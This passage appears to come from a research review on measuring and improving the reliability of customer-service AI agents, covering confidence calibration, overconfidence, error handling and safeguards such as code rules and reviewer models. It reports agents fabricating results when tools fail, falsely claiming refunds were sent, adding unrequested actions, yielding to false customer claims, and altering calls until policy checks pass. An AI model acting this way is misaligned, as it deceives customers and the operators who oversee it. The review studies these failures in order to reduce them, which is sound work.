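These rates don't transfer directly to customer service. A model may be able to recall a historical fact or multiply two numbers on its own, but it has no independent information about what a customer paid for a flight. It should rely on the booking record unless something else contradicts it. A useful test therefore needs a conflict that the agent can detect, such as a refund tool that returns $630 for a $420 ticket, or a booking record that disagrees with the customer's receipt. A good agent would check again or hand the case over.

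Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls only modestly reduced their use of wrong tool results. Across six models, the use of wrong arithmetic fell from 40.2% to 30.4% and the use of false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked.

### Making errors easier to act on

An agent may respond wrongly even to a clear error message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied how a model's next action depends on the way it receives an error. Normally, the error text replaces the tool's result. When a temporary error arrived that way, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the software restated the error in a separate note and removed the failed call from the conversation, the same five almost always took the right action.

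Removing the failed call made the agent less likely to stop when the error was permanent, such as a refusal of access. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped calling the tool in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, but in only 2% when the software had removed the failed call. The model stopped every time when the software kept the failed call and added the same note after it as a new message, which let the model see both what it had tried and what to do next.

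Woo and colleagues tested that last arrangement on Zhu and colleagues' tasks, where it raised success after error messages by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, perhaps because correcting one step in a long conversation often doesn't change the final state. In a small trial, a coding agent that couldn't access the data it needed reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note. Without the note, it reported the problem in half to two-thirds of runs, and in a third to half it wrote a results file with made-up contents.

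For temporary errors, the model gets a note to expect a retry to succeed. This advice is reasonable for a lookup, but it could lead the agent to pay a refund twice. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend giving it only for reads and for calls that the software can safely repeat.

Changing how error messages are delivered can't help when there is no error message. Software can create one by checking a tool's result before the agent uses it. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested this on 80 tasks with plausible but wrong values. Their software attached a note to the tool's result, naming the property the result violated and the tools the agent could use to recover. Woo and colleagues report that this raised success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

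This kind of check could catch a $260 refund that should be $360. It wouldn't catch the cancellation of booking B, because every result in that run was correct and the mistake was the agent's assumption about which flight the customer meant.

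## Measuring whether the agent knows when it is likely to be wrong

An agent about to cancel the wrong booking might give some sign that it is unsure which flight the customer meant. If so, the company could let it make the cancellations that are probably right and hold back the others. This requires a confidence score for each run or action, and evidence that mistakes are more common when the score is low.

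### Ways of obtaining a confidence figure

The simplest way is to ask the agent how confident it is. After every run, Rabanser and colleagues gave the agent the whole conversation, told it to consider any errors, missing steps or ambiguities, and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A tester can also ask before the run, when the agent has seen only the request, or partway through. The timing determines what a company can do with the answer. In the Denver cancellation, the company could send the case to an employee if the rating was low at the start, or stop the cancellation if it was low after call 6. After call 8, the refund has already gone out, so the company can only review it.

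Another method uses the probability that the model computes for each token it writes. If a tool call has *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L, their product is the probability that the model would write exactly that call, given the preceding text. Longer calls tend to have lower products even when they are correct, so testers often use the geometric mean, (*p*₁ × … × *p*_L)^(1/*L*), instead. The model computes these probabilities anyway, but many providers don't reveal them. The score may also miss the mistakes that matter most. If the agent wrongly concludes in its reasoning that B is the flight to cancel, "B" becomes very predictable in the call that follows, so the call can score high even though it cancels the wrong flight.

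Testers can also run the same case several times on copies of the database and use the share of runs that agree as a measure of the agent's confidence. This multiplies the cost of running the agent, and it is misleading when the agent repeats its mistakes. The predictable agent from the earlier comparison, for instance, could look as certain about the tasks it always fails as about those it always completes.

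### Calibration error, discrimination and the Brier score

Let *c*ᵢ be the agent's confidence in run *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. To measure calibration, a tester sorts the *N* runs into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin *b*, with *n*_b runs, the tester compares the average confidence *c̄*_b with the success rate *ȳ*_b:

calibration error = sum over bins of (*n*_b / *N*) × |*ȳ*_b − *c̄*_b|.

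Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on runs that succeed than on runs that fail. The usual measure is again the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half.

The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², so lower is better. If a run's true probability of success is *p* and the agent states *c*, the expected score is

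*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

The last term disappears only when *c* equals *p*, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

Suppose three agents each succeed in 80 of 100 runs.

| | Constant agent | Informative agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it says | 80% every time | 95% on 80 runs (76 succeed), 20% on the other 20 (4 succeed) | 99% and 90% on those same two groups |
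| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Failures among the 20 least confident runs | About 4, by chance | 16 | 16 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence for every run. An employee with time to review 20 runs therefore has to choose them at random and will find about four of the 20 failures. The overconfident agent has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score of the three, yet the employee would find 16 failures by reviewing the 20 runs where its confidence is lowest. After enough past runs, the company can also easily correct this agent's confidence by reading "99%" as 95% and "90%" as 20%, but no such correction would help the employee find the constant agent's failures.

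A company choosing which cases to review needs discrimination. It also needs calibration if it sets a fixed threshold, such as allowing a refund only when the agent is at least 95% sure.

Small tests exaggerate calibration error. With 78 runs spread evenly over five bins, the success rate in each bin will differ from the true probability by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated agent will typically show an error of about 0.08. Repeated runs of the same few tasks exaggerate the error further because their results aren't independent.

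### How overconfident agents are

The widest gap between predicted and actual success comes from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three leading models of the time attempted 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it or see the test results. In one version of the review, the second copy assessed whether the proposed fix was correct, and in another it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

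| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Those made after an ordinary review had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Those made before the attempt did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the estimator had less information then. The difference was in the same direction for all three models, but with 100 tasks it could be due to chance.

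Estimates of the chance of success made during a run fell as the run went on. By three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate had dropped to 17%, below its actual success rate. The drop did little to show which runs would fail, because confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

The 55-point gap for Gemini partly reflects the difficulty of the tasks. An agent that always estimates a 77% chance of success is 55 points overconfident if it succeeds 22% of the time, but 3 points underconfident if it succeeds 80% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't show how overconfident an agent will be about routine refunds.

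The Princeton study is closer to customer service because it includes the τ-bench airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, on both the airline tasks and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that failure is easier to foresee on the airline tasks because the agent has a limited set of actions, and that the agent may be able to judge how it is doing from the simulated customer's replies.

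They take the better calibration as a sign that training has reduced overconfidence, but rising accuracy can produce the same trend. If an agent always says 95% and its success rate rises from 40% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 0.55 to 0.15, although it is no better at predicting when it will fail. Comparing models on tasks where they have equal success rates would help separate the two explanations.

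The study's summary score for predictability has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the Brier score, so the constant agent gets 0.84 even though its confidence is the same for every run. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time and always reported 95% confidence would get 0.95. A buyer should therefore ask for the AUROC as well.

### Which method works best for customer service

The Princeton researchers used only the agent's own assessment because, they argued, users of leading models usually have no other practical choice. Repeating a run doesn't require special access either, though it costs more. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared the methods on the airline, shop and telecom tasks of τ²-bench and on a fourth test of tool use. They tested five models, mostly small, and compared each run with three more runs of the same task.

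| Source of the confidence figure | Extra work per case | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The agent's own assessment of the run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between the final messages | Three runs | 0.603 |
| Agreement between the types of action | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between outcomes, as judged by another model | Three runs and three model calls | 0.686 |

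These averages overstate how well every method works, because they use the best variant for each model and test, chosen after the results are known. A company can't know in advance which variant that will be. Methods with many variants, such as token probabilities, benefit most. For one model on the telecom tasks, token probabilities scored 0.73 when averaged over the turns but 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone, which means the agent was usually more confident in runs that failed.

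Models also differ in how well their self-assessments distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but the AUROC of one kind of self-assessment was 0.36 for Qwen and 0.66 for MiniMax. Each had only 13 failed runs, so the exact values are very uncertain, but the difference is still a reason to test confidence separately for each model and each kind of request.

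Agreement between final messages did worst on average, which makes sense if an agent ends failed and successful runs with the same kind of reassuring message. Agreement between outcomes can also mislead. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and outcome agreement scored 0.34 on them because most comparisons were between two failed runs.

The agent could instead repeat only the next step, which would take less computation. For example, it could generate the cancellation call several times and proceed if the versions agree. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks and got an AUROC of at most 0.588. Repeating whole runs gives a stronger signal, perhaps because a new run can make a different choice at an early step, while a repeated call is based on the same earlier choices.

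### Whether a warning comes in time

A customer-service agent needs a warning that it is likely to be wrong before it takes a write action. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how early confidence becomes useful. Five open models searched the web for answers to difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end, but no signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way.

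Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence referred to a plan they later dropped. In the last step, confidence rose 15 points above its earlier average in correct runs and fell 6 points below it in incorrect ones. An agent can presumably tell when it has found no good answer, whereas a faulty program can look finished. This may be why these agents distinguished success from failure much better at the end than the code reviewers did.

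Li and colleagues recommend asking for the agent's confidence at the end of a task and trying again if it is low. That works for research questions but not for a refund. If the same pattern holds for customer service, a company should ask for confidence after the agent has settled on a booking and an amount, but before it issues the refund.

Training might produce earlier warnings. In October, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The model made several attempts at each task. After each attempt, every step received a reward of

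1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the confidence at that step and *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the Brier score turned round so that higher is better. The training also rewarded success and the correct format, and discouraged the model from giving the same confidence everywhere or only extreme values.

In a simulated household, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward. A version trained only to state its confidence in the right format didn't improve, so the gain came from the calibration reward. But much of the gain was the model learning how rare success was. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts are longer than successful ones, and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so a model that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had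 a calibration error near zero.

Discrimination over the first three steps also improved, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of task difficulty. The household agent showed no clear improvement on that comparison. It had learned to recognise tasks it was likely to fail, but not attempts that were going wrong. In a second environment of text games, the agent gained some ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts in the first few steps.

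A company that knows which tasks an agent tends to fail can send those tasks to employees. Repeated test runs can provide much of this information, at least for requests like those in the test. But if an agent fails at an ordinary cancellation one time in fifty, neither test runs nor, so far, this training can identify which attempt is about to go wrong.

A confidence score can also look better than it is because it tracks how far a run has progressed. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts at household tasks, the trained model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, while a formula that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79. Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Testers should therefore compare confidence at the same point in each run, such as just before the first write action.

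Even perfectly calibrated confidence in individual steps also can't replace confidence in the whole run, because the chance of getting every step right depends on how often errors at different steps occur in the same run.

### Certainty from tool results

One proposed cause of overconfidence is that agents take tool results at face value. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested whether the kind of tool matters. A small model answered factual questions, for which the tool was web search, and mathematics problems, for which the tool ran programs. It did each task without the tool, with the tool on instruction alone, and with the tool after training. The table gives its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

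| Questions | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (programs) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (programs) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running programs made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy search results and the definite feedback from programs. A crash or an impossible number shows that something is wrong with a program, but a search nearly always returns something plausible. The experiment changed the tool and measured confidence directly, so it is good evidence that tools can affect confidence. However, it used only one small model, which was very overconfident throughout.

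A customer-service agent's tools fall between the two. A booking lookup returns exact data but doesn't show whether the agent opened the right booking. In that respect it is more like a search, and an agent may become more confident in its choice just because the record is complete and orderly.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) also found that agents are more likely to make up answers when a tool fails without a clear signal. They introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents working with real files and databases. Between 6% and 26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The share reached 38% when the tool returned only part of the data, but agents mostly admitted failure when the tool refused access outright. A monitor that compared the agents' work with the tool outputs and told them what to correct reduced made-up answers from 17.3%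 to 10.8%.

Yang and colleagues gave altered search results to four leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6), and each repeated the false content about half the time. In three open models, a simple classifier could tell correct from altered arithmetic results almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. This suggests that the models have information about the error that isn't reflected in their answers, although half the altered numbers had the wrong sign, which may have made them easy to detect.

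Training models to act on signs that they may be wrong is difficult. Rewarding models for resisting false search results reduced how often they repeated those results by at most 4.7 percentage points. In the model with that largest reduction, the training also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the search results were correct.

### Training and grading that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than an abstention. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, so guessing pays only when

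*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With a penalty of 9 points, the agent should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Most customer-service tests also penalize a wrong action no more than a handoff to an employee. If the right outcome is a $360 refund, τ-bench gives zero both to an agent that refunds $420 and to one that hands the case to an employee. Training an agent to score well on such tasks encourages it to attempt the refund even when it is unsure of the amount. Only the refusal tasks, which an agent can pass by doing nothing, discourage this.

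Rewards can change a model's stated confidence, as the household experiment showed for whole attempts and Xuan and colleagues showed for answers based on search. Xuan and colleagues first tried a reward that gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. With zero confidence, a wrong answer earned as much as a right one, so the model could avoid a penalty for a wrong answer by stating zero confidence. Their preferred version gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, and still rewards well-calibrated confidence within those limits. Across three small models, training for calibration reduced the calibration error by up to 68% and improved the AUROC by up to 17%. With the preferred reward, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained only for accuracy.

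A remedy can work without establishing the cause, however, since models could be overconfident for some other reason and still respond to a reward for honesty. In the table above, confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with programs, which suggests that training to use tools has no single effect. More accurate stated confidence also may not change what an agent does, since an agent can report doubt about an action and still take it. A direct test would train two copies of a customer-service agent, penalise wrong write actions more than handovers in only one of them, and count how often each acts wrongly or hands over needlessly.

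### Reasoning that justifies an action

An agent may also become certain because it defends a decision it has already made. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this as an interpretation of its results, in which all three methods tested were overconfident. Relatedly, *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier studies that found an agent's stated plan or reason for using a tool may sound plausible even though it didn't determine the outcome.

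In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the instruction to look for bugs comes closest to a test, because it tells the reviewer to search for reasons why a fix might fail. In one example, the ordinary reviewer gave a small, tidy fix an 85% chance of working, but the fix failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the required field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

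Across all the tasks, the instruction lowered every model's confidence, but not always much more for bad fixes than for good ones. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on bad fixes and 11 on good ones, and rescaling the ordinary estimates achieved far better calibration. Gemini's fell by 18 points on bad fixes and 5 on good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Those larger drops on bad fixes are what one would expect if the instruction had made the two models check their work, but neither difference was statistically significant.

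In the same experiment, commitment to a decision can explain at most part of the overconfidence, because the reviewer was a separate copy that hadn't written the fix and was still overconfident. GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of fixes. A model may find coherent work convincing, whoever produced it.

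More reasoning has no consistent effect either. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which strengthening a model's reasoning made it hallucinate more when using tools. Yang and colleagues studied a different fault, repeating false tool results, and found that two Qwen models did this less often when they reasoned before answering. The larger model's rate fell from 76% to 58% with search and from 38% to 19% with arithmetic. A company therefore can't assume that turning on extended reasoning will reduce its agent's errors or increase them.

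### Pressure to satisfy the customer

Developers train models on people's preferences, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. An agent may therefore accept a customer's claim that it should check. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) varied how much a conversation let the user push back. Models agreed with the user more often when the conversation had more turns, feedback and chances to revise, all of which support conversations have. When the user pushed for a wrong answer, these features lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

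The newest models are better at resisting false claims when they only have to answer questions. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites a comparison of 22 models in which advanced ones followed a false claim, stated with authority, on at most 11% of questions, compared with 80% for an older model. It also cites a study in which an agent assessing sales leads accepted the claim of a salesperson with a stake in the outcome in nearly every case where company records contradicted it. Resisting false claims when answering questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist a customer who falsely insists that they are a Gold member.

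*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that studies of unauthorised refunds often report only how often customer pressure works, which favours an agent that refuses everybody. It also counts how often agents refuse customers whose identity they have verified. A tester can check for both errors with pairs of conversations in which the customer is equally insistent but right in only one. An agent with good judgment gives way when the customer is right and refuses when the customer is wrong.

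These experiments change the pressure and measure the result, so they show that pressure can cause wrong answers and actions. They don't show whether it also makes an agent more certain, since an agent could give in while still reporting a low chance that the customer is right.

Agents also take unnecessary actions when nobody is pressing them to. Sierra reports that, on its banking tasks, many models carried out the expected actions correctly and then added others without the customer's permission. For example, an agent that had to order a replacement card might also file a fraud dispute. These additions count as confident wrong actions because asking the customer one question would have prevented them. Sierra describes Claude Opus 4.6 as more eager to add actions and Opus 4.7 as better at stopping once the work was done.

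A general tendency to be helpful would explain this behaviour, but the data so far are only consistent with that explanation and don't confirm it. Two versions of a model differ in many ways, and Sierra's comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. A company could test its own agent by running the same tasks with and without a rule that it must ask before doing anything the customer hasn't requested. If the rule removes the extra actions and leaves the expected ones intact, the agent could already tell them apart without the rule.

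## Deciding which actions need a check, a confirmation or a person

Once a company has measured how often its agent is right, it can decide which actions the agent can take alone. Sending every refund to an employee would prevent most of the agent's mistakes, but it would also remove the reason for having an agent. The decision should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how much work it would take to prevent one.

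### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right about an action, *L* the average loss from a wrong one, and *H* the cost of a handover. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Acting alone is cheaper than a handover when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *H*, or *p* > 1 − *H*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong refund costs $200, including the work of handling the complaint, and a handover costs $6 in employee time. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − 6/200, or 97%, and this threshold rises with the cost of a mistake.

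| Cost of a mistake | The agent should act alone above |
|---|---|
| $6 or less | Any chance of being right |
| $20 | 70% |
| $60 | 90% |
| $200 | 97% |
| $600 | 99% |
| $2,000 | 99.7% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time should therefore change a seat by itself if a mistake costs $60, but pass a refund request to a person if a mistake costs $200.

If employees get a share *e* of cases wrong, the threshold falls to 1 − *H*/*L* − *e*. For the $200 refund, it is 96% if *e* is 1%. If employees can't take every case below the threshold, they should get the cases with the largest expected loss. A refund with a 98% chance of being right and a possible loss of $1,000 should go to an employee before one with an 80% chance and a possible loss of $50, because the expected losses are $20 and $10.

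The rule saves nothing if the agent's confidence is no higher on runs that succeed than on runs that fail. Suppose two perfectly calibrated agents each get 950 of 1,000 refunds right. The first reports 95% confidence every time, which is below the threshold, so employees handle all 1,000 cases at a cost of $6,000. The second reports 99.5% on 800 cases, of which 796 succeed, and 77% on the other 200, of which 154 succeed. The company lets the second agent act on the 800, loses $800 on four mistakes, and spends $1,200 having employees handle the other 200, for a total of $2,000.

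The company also needs evidence that cases above the threshold really succeed that often. By the 3/*N* rule for rare mistakes, it needs about 100 different cases without an error to support a 97% threshold, and about 1,000 to support 99.7%.

A check before the action is a cheaper alternative to handing over every doubtful case. Suppose it costs *c*, catches a share *q* of the wrong actions, and blocks a share *b* of the right ones, and that every blocked action goes to an employee. Compared with letting the agent act alone, the average saving per case is

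(1 − *p*)*q*(*L* − *H*) − *pbH* − *c*.

Suppose a check on the $200 refund costs five cents, catches half the mistakes and blocks a tenth of the correct actions. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the check saves about $4.23 per case. If the agent is right 99.5% of the time, the check loses 16 cents per case, because nearly all the refunds it stops are correct. A company should therefore measure its checks again whenever it changes the model.

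### What each safeguard can catch

The table applies five safeguards to the Denver cancellation, in which the customer wants to cancel booking A and is owed $360.

| Safeguard | Can catch | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule enforced in code | Cancelling a basic fare after 24 hours, or refunding $420 | Cancelling the wrong booking when the policy allows it | Writing and maintaining the rules |
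| Second model's review | The same faults, and a skipped question or confirmation | Anything the second model misreads | A model call for each write action |
| Reminder of the policy before the write | A rule the agent has lost track of | A mistake about the facts | A slightly longer prompt |
| Customer's confirmation | Cancelling the wrong booking | A refund that is too large | An extra message for the customer |
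| Handover | Most of these faults, if the employee checks | The employee's own mistakes | Staff time and a wait |

Asking the customer to confirm an action works best when a mistake would hurt the customer. If the agent asks "Shall I cancel your flight on 26 June?", a customer who meant 12 June will probably object. But a customer who is offered a refund of $420 instead of $360 has no reason to object and may not know about the fee. Confirmation also does not expose a customer who falsely claims to be a Gold member. An airline therefore needs its own check for refunds, discounts and compensation, even when the customer has said yes.

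Checks on write actions also miss some false statements. If an agent says it has sent a refund but never called the refund tool, the check has nothing to inspect. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports this limitation in its own system, and *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, does not cover rules about what an agent may say. Comparing the agent's claims with the log, as described earlier, can catch these false statements.

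### Rules enforced in code

A rule in code works like the guards that Rabinovich and colleagues used to find near misses, but it checks each call before the tool carries it out and can refuse it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the median check on the τ²-bench airline tasks took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once. In the same study, when agents broke the policy, enforcement improved compliance without reducing task success.

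A few rules can greatly improve a weak agent. *NOMOS* cites earlier work in which four hand-written rules raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Translating the policy into rules takes most of the work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom policies with 45 rules for 43 tools, written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the policies that software can enforce when the agent calls a tool. Two are stricter than the policy, so they can block calls it allows.

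A rule that uses only the tool call as input can't check the procedural requirements that make up about two-thirds of the airline policy. For example, the call to cancel a booking is identical whether or not the customer has said yes, so the rule must allow the cancellation in both cases or block it in both. More computation doesn't help, because the missing information is in the conversation. A company can instead have the customer press a "confirm" button, which creates a record that code can check.

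### A second model's review

Kang and colleagues compared rules written in code with a reviewer, which is a second copy of the agent's model. Before each write action, the reviewer reads the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation, and marks each requirement as met or not met. It then allows the action or blocks it with a message naming the missing step. The table shows how many of 50 airline tasks each agent completed in all four runs.

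| Agent | Safeguard | Tasks to refuse (24) | Tasks needing a write (26) | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 46% |
| | Code rules | 21 | 5 | 52% |
| | Reviewer | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 72% |
| | Code rules | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| | Reviewer | 24 | 15 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 48% |
| | Code rules | 19 | 3 | 44% |
| | Reviewer | 24 | 6 | 60% |

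The code rules hurt Claude's performance overall. They blocked 78.5% of its write calls, compared with 37.1% for the reviewer, and it completed eight fewer of the tasks that needed a write. The rules also gave a fixed error message, and Kang and colleagues suggest that agents changed the call until the rule accepted it, without making the lookup they had skipped. Among the write calls that Claude completed on these tasks, the share with a skipped lookup rose from 14.7% to 35.5% with code rules and fell to 4.2% with the reviewer. These results come from one set of rules, mostly written by a model, and better rules might avoid the problem.

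Most of the reviewer's gains came from refusals. Across the three agents, it added 13 successes on tasks the agent should refuse and two on tasks that needed a write. A company whose customers mostly ask for things the policy allows can therefore expect a smaller benefit. In the shop, where seven of 114 tasks call for a refusal, the reviewer helped GPT-5.4 succeed in all four runs on one more task. In telecom, the gain was also one task out of 114.

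The reviewer needs to see the conversation. When Kang and colleagues removed it from a simpler version of the reviewer, GPT-5.4's success rate on tasks that needed a write fell from 26% to zero. Having the agent check its own call with the same policy and checklist raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 from 46% to 50%, while a separate review raised it to 58%, a difference of only four tasks. A smaller reviewer reached 52% and reduced the cost of a run by about 13%.

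The review also gave some protection against false claims that a supervisor had approved the request. When the conversation included such a claim, GPT-5.4 passed 21 of the 24 refusal tasks in all four runs with the reviewer and 18 without it.

### Reminders and confirmations

Cuadron and colleagues built SABER after their regression linked write actions to failures. Before a write action, a helper model restates the tool call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The helper also adds a short summary of the relevant rules to the agent's reasoning. To keep old confirmations from distracting the agent, it divides the conversation into blocks and keeps only those most relevant to the customer's latest message. Only about one turn in six needs a confirmation.

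The table gives average success over three runs per task, without and with SABER.

| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking-235B | GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% (+14.0) | 45.3% → 62.6% (+17.3) | 51.3% → 56.0% (+4.7) |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% (+19.7) | 78.9% → 82.0% (+3.1) | 72.1% → 80.3% (+8.2) |
| Shop, original | 64.3% → 71.6% (+7.3) | 77.1% → 76.5% (−0.6) | 73.3% → 78.3% (+5.0) |
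| Shop, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% (+10.8) | 81.4% → 83.0% (+1.6) | 82.3% → 81.0% (−1.3) |

The corrected tasks give a better measure of SABER's effect, and on those it helped Qwen most. On the airline tasks, Claude gained 8.2 points. GPT-5 gained 3.1, but that is about five runs out of 150 and could easily be chance. On the shop tasks, SABER had little effect on Claude or GPT-5, which both already succeeded more than 80% of the time.

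Cuadron and colleagues also tested the parts separately with Qwen. On the corrected airline tasks, the reminder raised success from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmation raised it to 68.7%, and both together raised it to 78.7%. On the corrected shop tasks, success was about 81% with either part alone and 77.7% with both. The versions with only one part also removed old material from the conversation, so their gains can't be attributed to the reminder or the confirmation alone.

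Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the customers who confirmed these actions. A simulated customer can check each proposed action against written instructions that state the customer's goal. Real customers may say yes without reading, especially if the agent asks several times. Confirmation could therefore help less with real customers, and a trial should record how often they reject wrong actions.

### Extra care for difficult requests

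Checking every request the same way wastes time on simple ones. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, tested a system that reserves extra deliberation for complex requests. After each customer message, the agent's model classifies the conversation as simple or complex. A request is complex if, for example, it involves several orders or has a fallback, such as "exchange it if you have my size, otherwise refund me". Once the model classifies the conversation as complex, the agent follows a slower procedure for the rest of it. The agent can ask about conflicts in the customer's instructions, and before every write action it checks the record, the details, and whether the action would block something the customer wants later.

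The researchers ran each τ²-bench task four times and counted it as solved if at least three runs succeeded. They had already used transcripts of the ordinary agent to identify the tasks with conflicting or dependent demands. The right half of the table shows the published totals minus those tasks.

| Simulated customer and agent | Difficult tasks: ordinary | Difficult tasks: routed | Other tasks: ordinary | Other tasks: routed |
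|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3.5 | 37 of 61 | 45 of 61 | 30 of 53 | 29 of 53 |
| Shop: Gemini 2.5, ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 of 61 | 53 of 61 | 48 of 53 | 36 of 53 |
| Shop: Gemini 3.5, Gemini 3.5 | 41 of 61 | 45 of 61 | 48 of 53 | 48 of 53 |
| Airline: Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3.5 | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Airline: Gemini 2.5, ChatGPT 5.5 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

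Success on difficult requests improved in all five set-ups. But with ChatGPT 5.5, success on the full set of shop tasks fell from 84.2% to 78.1%, and the table shows that the agent solved 12 fewer of the tasks outside the difficult group. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine tasks can dilute or mask the benefit, but dilution could only shrink a gain, so it doesn't explain the fall.

That fall is puzzling because the study reports that the system sent only difficult shop tasks to the slower procedure. If so, the other tasks ran much as before, and something besides the extra deliberation changed their results. Similar variation could also explain some of the gains, which range from two to eight tasks. Running the ordinary agent again would show how much its results vary from run to run. The study is promising evidence that the slower procedure helps with difficult requests, but only weak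 evidence that routing doesn't harm the rest.

The extra care takes time. Across eight shop tasks that changed from failure to success, the average conversation grew from 36 to 74 seconds and the average number of tool calls from 4.6 to 9.5. Customers sent only slightly more messages, up from 6.3 to 7.0.

The break-even rule depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the difficulty of the request, so a company should route requests by both. A request to refund one $2,000 ticket can be simple and still deserve a check.

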